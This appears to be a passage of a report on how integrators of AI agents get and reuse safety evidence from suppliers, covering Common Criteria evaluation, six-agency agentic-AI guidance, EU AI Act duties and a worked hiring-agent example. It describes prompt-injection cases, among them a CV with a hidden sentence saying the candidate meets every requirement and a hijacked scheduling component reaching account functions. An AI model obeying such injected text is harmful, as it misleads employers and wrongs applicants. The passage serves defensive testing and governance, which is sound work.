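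The integrator usually finds the assumptions in a safety manual, which also explains how the chip can fail and what the surrounding design must do about it. When two companies share the development work, a development interface agreement sets out who does each safety task and who provides which evidence. ISO 26262 also accepts a good record in earlier use as evidence, but only if the new conditions closely match the old ones. The software Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4 would not have qualified, because the two rockets flew different trajectories.

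The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, includes a method called composed evaluation for products that work together. If a database runs on an operating system, for example, the developer lists the functions the database needs from the operating system. Evaluators check whether the operating system's own evaluation covered those functions, test the two products together and look for weaknesses in the combination. The highest composed rating covers only attackers of fairly modest ability, because the operating system's developer may not disclose enough of its design for a deeper analysis.

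Smart cards go through a related process, composite evaluation, which can cover much stronger attackers. The laboratory that evaluated the chip prepares a report for the laboratory evaluating the software that runs on it. The report covers the attacks the first laboratory tried and the protections the software must add. For example, the software may have to repeat a security check because a laser pulse can make the chip skip an instruction. The second laboratory then attacks the finished card.

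A supplier of hardened models could write a similar manual. For Meta SecAlign, the integrator would have to put untrusted text in the input role, remove delimiters from that text and run the adapter at the tested strength. These conditions are easy to state and mostly easy to check. The supplier's promise would still be weaker than the chip maker's, because nobody can yet set a reliable upper limit on how often a new attack will succeed against a language model.

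### What six security agencies recommend for agents

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents because security risks often come from interactions between components.

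The agencies instead recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. For each command, they ask what would happen if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or never came. They then look for possible causes throughout the system, including in parts that meet their specifications. For Ariane 5, this would have meant asking what happens if the guidance unit receives its shutdown command in flight.

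In one scenario from the guidance, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing its permissions. The agent checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old approval and lets the component reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A test of the original component might have found nothing wrong, but an STPA analyst would have asked how long the approval should last.

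The agencies advise integrators to check that each third-party component comes from a trusted source, keep a registry of these components, and allow only approved versions of approved tools. They also advise integrators to recheck those versions regularly and ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. These measures help against a tool that changes after vetting, but they help less if the tool runs on the publisher's own server.

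For integrations, the agencies want the system to check permissions at every request and apply controls wherever information enters or leaves. They also recommend repeating tests with different tools, models and levels of access, and with and without other agents. This advice fits the evidence that a model's safety can change when it is given tools or moved to another harness.

Under the guidance, organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author of the guidance, repeats the advice on access in its announcement. Organizations should give agents little autonomy at first and extend it gradually, and a person should approve high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

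The agencies recommend these limits partly because they doubt current testing. They warn that evaluation results can shift with small changes of wording and that tests can miss real operating conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If so, it makes sense to limit what an agent can damage. But the guidance is voluntary, and it gives little indication of which of its more than 100 recommendations come first. A small integrator could reasonably start by narrowing the agent's permissions and limiting it to low-risk tasks, since neither step depends on a test result.

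### Who is responsible for which part

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, advises system owners, the organizations responsible for a whole AI system. It is an addendum, released for public consultation, to guidelines and a companion guide from 2024. An owner can't rely on a supplier's test report alone, but may have little power to make the supplier explain it.

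The Frontier Model Forum instead divides responsibility among several groups. Model developers should anticipate likely uses, assess general risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers should handle sandboxing, permissions and monitoring. Outside services, such as shops that an agent visits, may be able to detect how much authority the agent has. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant.

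The Forum defines the fifth group, the suppliers of tools and harnesses, but gives it no duties. This gap is surprising because changing only the harness can greatly change how often attacks succeed. The integrator's role is also unclear, because the Forum first describes developers as those who build an agent or its underlying system, but then gives them duties that mostly concern models. An integrator who neither trains the model nor serves the final customers could conclude that testing the combination is someone else's job. The Singaporean approach avoids this problem by starting from the whole system, though it gives suppliers less direct guidance.

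### Two levels of duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these responsibilities into legal duties. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and for AI systems built for particular uses. In both cases, most duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops the model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

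Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that plan to build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. At a minimum, this information must cover each model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, and the technical means needed for integration.

Safety test results aren't on that minimum list. The provider must record its evaluation results in a separate file, which regulators can request. An integrator might argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without its attack success rates, but the provider can reply that the list doesn't mention those rates and that the Act protects trade secrets. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing, but they don't have to send the full results to integrators.

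The second level covers high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit scoring. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring system carries out this assessment without an outside body.

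Article 25(4), as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, connects the two levels by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a model, tool, service or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that the duty covers many kinds of supplier, and that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. The law lets the two parties decide what the agreement contains, so a small firm may struggle to get detailed test records from a large model developer.

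The duties at the two levels also start on different dates. Those for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Most high-risk duties were due to start on that second date too, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament approved it at first reading on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Until December 2027, the maker of a model inside a hiring agent therefore has duties under the Act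 that the agent's builder doesn't yet have.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without building a system from scratch. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* lists three ways this happens. The company can put its own name on an existing high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one that leaves it high-risk, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a personnel department that sets up a general office agent to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system.

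In these cases, the original provider normally has to cooperate and share information with the new provider. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters the purpose the provider assessed. Article 43 then requires a new assessment. The definition is based on a change's effect, so a small adapter can count if it makes the system unsafe.

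For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a different test. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Meta SecAlign's training used 19,157 examples. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per example, that training would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/20,000 of the threshold.

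The threshold spares small companies from documenting a model they barely changed, but it doesn't measure how a change affects safety. Training on 1,000 harmless-looking examples can undo much of a model's refusal training, yet it would fall far below the threshold. Changes that improve safety can fall below it too. If an independent company hardened someone else's model with the Meta SecAlign recipe, Article 53 would probably not require it to give integrators documentation of the hardening, even though the hardening is what they would be paying for. Article 25(4) would fill this gap only for integrators building a high-risk system.

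### Does the Act assume that safe parts make a safe system?

The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and no provision lets a provider replace the assessment of a high-risk system with test reports on its parts. Article 9 requires the provider to test the high-risk system itself against metrics suited to its purpose. The technical documentation must explain how the software components feed into one another, and how the provider used, integrated or modified any third-party tools. Article 15 covers faults that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, and lists pre-trained components as a possible route for attack.

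Article 42 is the Act's main shortcut for cybersecurity. Under it, a high-risk system with a certificate from a recognized EU cybersecurity scheme can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The certificate has to be for the system, so a certified guard model doesn't give the whole agent this advantage.

The criticism is stronger outside the high-risk category. An agent that reads a user's email and sends files usually isn't high-risk, even if it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Its builder may have to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but the Act doesn't require a safety assessment of the combination. The Act may require safety testing only from the model's developer, and only if the model is among the most powerful. The voluntary code of practice for those models calls for testing them with tools and scaffolding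 like those the developer expects in use. This helps, but a developer can't reproduce every product built on its model.

Self-assessment is another weak point. The Act doesn't assume that safe parts make a safe system, but it often depends on the provider to understand this. A provider that misunderstands its suppliers' reports could rely on static attack rates for the model and the guard, test the finished agent lightly, and declare that it complies. The Act would hold that provider responsible, but an outside expert might look at the evidence only after something went wrong.

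### A hiring agent under the Act

Suppose a software firm builds an agent that ranks job applicants and invites the best ones to interviews. It combines a hardened model, a guard model that screens CVs for injections, a tool that reads the applicant database and a tool that sends email. Because the firm sells the agent under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, and the employers who use the agent are deployers. The employers will have to follow the firm's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the agent. Because the agent handles private files and affects people's livelihoods, using it would also be hard to reconcile with the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

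The suppliers don't have to prove that the agent is safe. They have to provide what the firm needs to prove it.

| Part | What the firm should get from the supplier | Evidence it can reuse | What it must test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model | Article 53 information, exact version, attack tests with all settings | Results for the same version and settings, mainly to choose between models | Hostile CVs, forbidden tool calls, bias in rankings |
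| Guard model | Policy, threshold, rates of missed attacks and false alarms | Results at the same policy and threshold, mainly to choose between guards | False alarms on real CVs, attacks that both guard and model miss |
| Database tool | Reviewed version, permissions it needs | Code review, while the version stays the same | Access to files that the task doesn't need |
| Email tool | Reviewed version, every way it can send data | Code review, while the version stays the same | Blocks on wrong recipients and attachments |

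The model supplier must provide the Article 53 information, but the firm will probably have to negotiate for the attack tests through the agreement under Article 25(4). The makers of the other parts must also sign such an agreement unless they publish their work under a free and open-source licence, an exemption that doesn't cover general-purpose models in the Act as adopted. A firm that downloads a free guard model may therefore receive only its public documentation.

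Attacks will probably succeed more often than the model's published rate suggests. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV saying that the candidate meets every requirement. Such a sentence is close to the agent's real task, and attacks of this kind worked far more often against Meta SecAlign than unrelated instructions did. The firm needs its own set of hostile CVs, preferably with testers who rewrite them after each failed attack. It should run them with and without the guard to see whether the two protections miss the same attacks.

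A guard's false alarms matter more here than in most products. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless CVs, an employer with 5,000 applicants could reject 50 people because of a security filter. If most of those people were writing in their second language, the filter would be discriminating, and the supplier's security report probably wouldn't mention it. The firm can have a person read every flagged CV, and it should compare false alarm rates between groups of applicants.

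Evidence about deterministic controls is the easiest to reuse. Suppose the harness lets the agent email an applicant only at the address in that person's file, and blocks attachments from other people's files. The firm's test of this rule will still be valid after the firm changes the model, as long as the rule, the email tool and the configuration stay the same. The test does not cover whether the agent ranks applicants fairly.

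Supplier agreements should include specific terms for updates. A supplier that hosts the model can replace it without the firm's knowledge, as happened to one of the judge models in Yang's tests. The firm should ask for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and enough time to repeat its tests. Otherwise, its technical documentation may no longer match the agent in use.

The customers can also change the agent. If an employer adds an adapter trained on its past hiring decisions, and the adapter makes the rankings discriminatory, the employer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. It would then need its own conformity assessment, though it knows much less about the agent than the firm does. The firm can avoid some of these cases by testing a range of permitted changes and including them in its original assessment.
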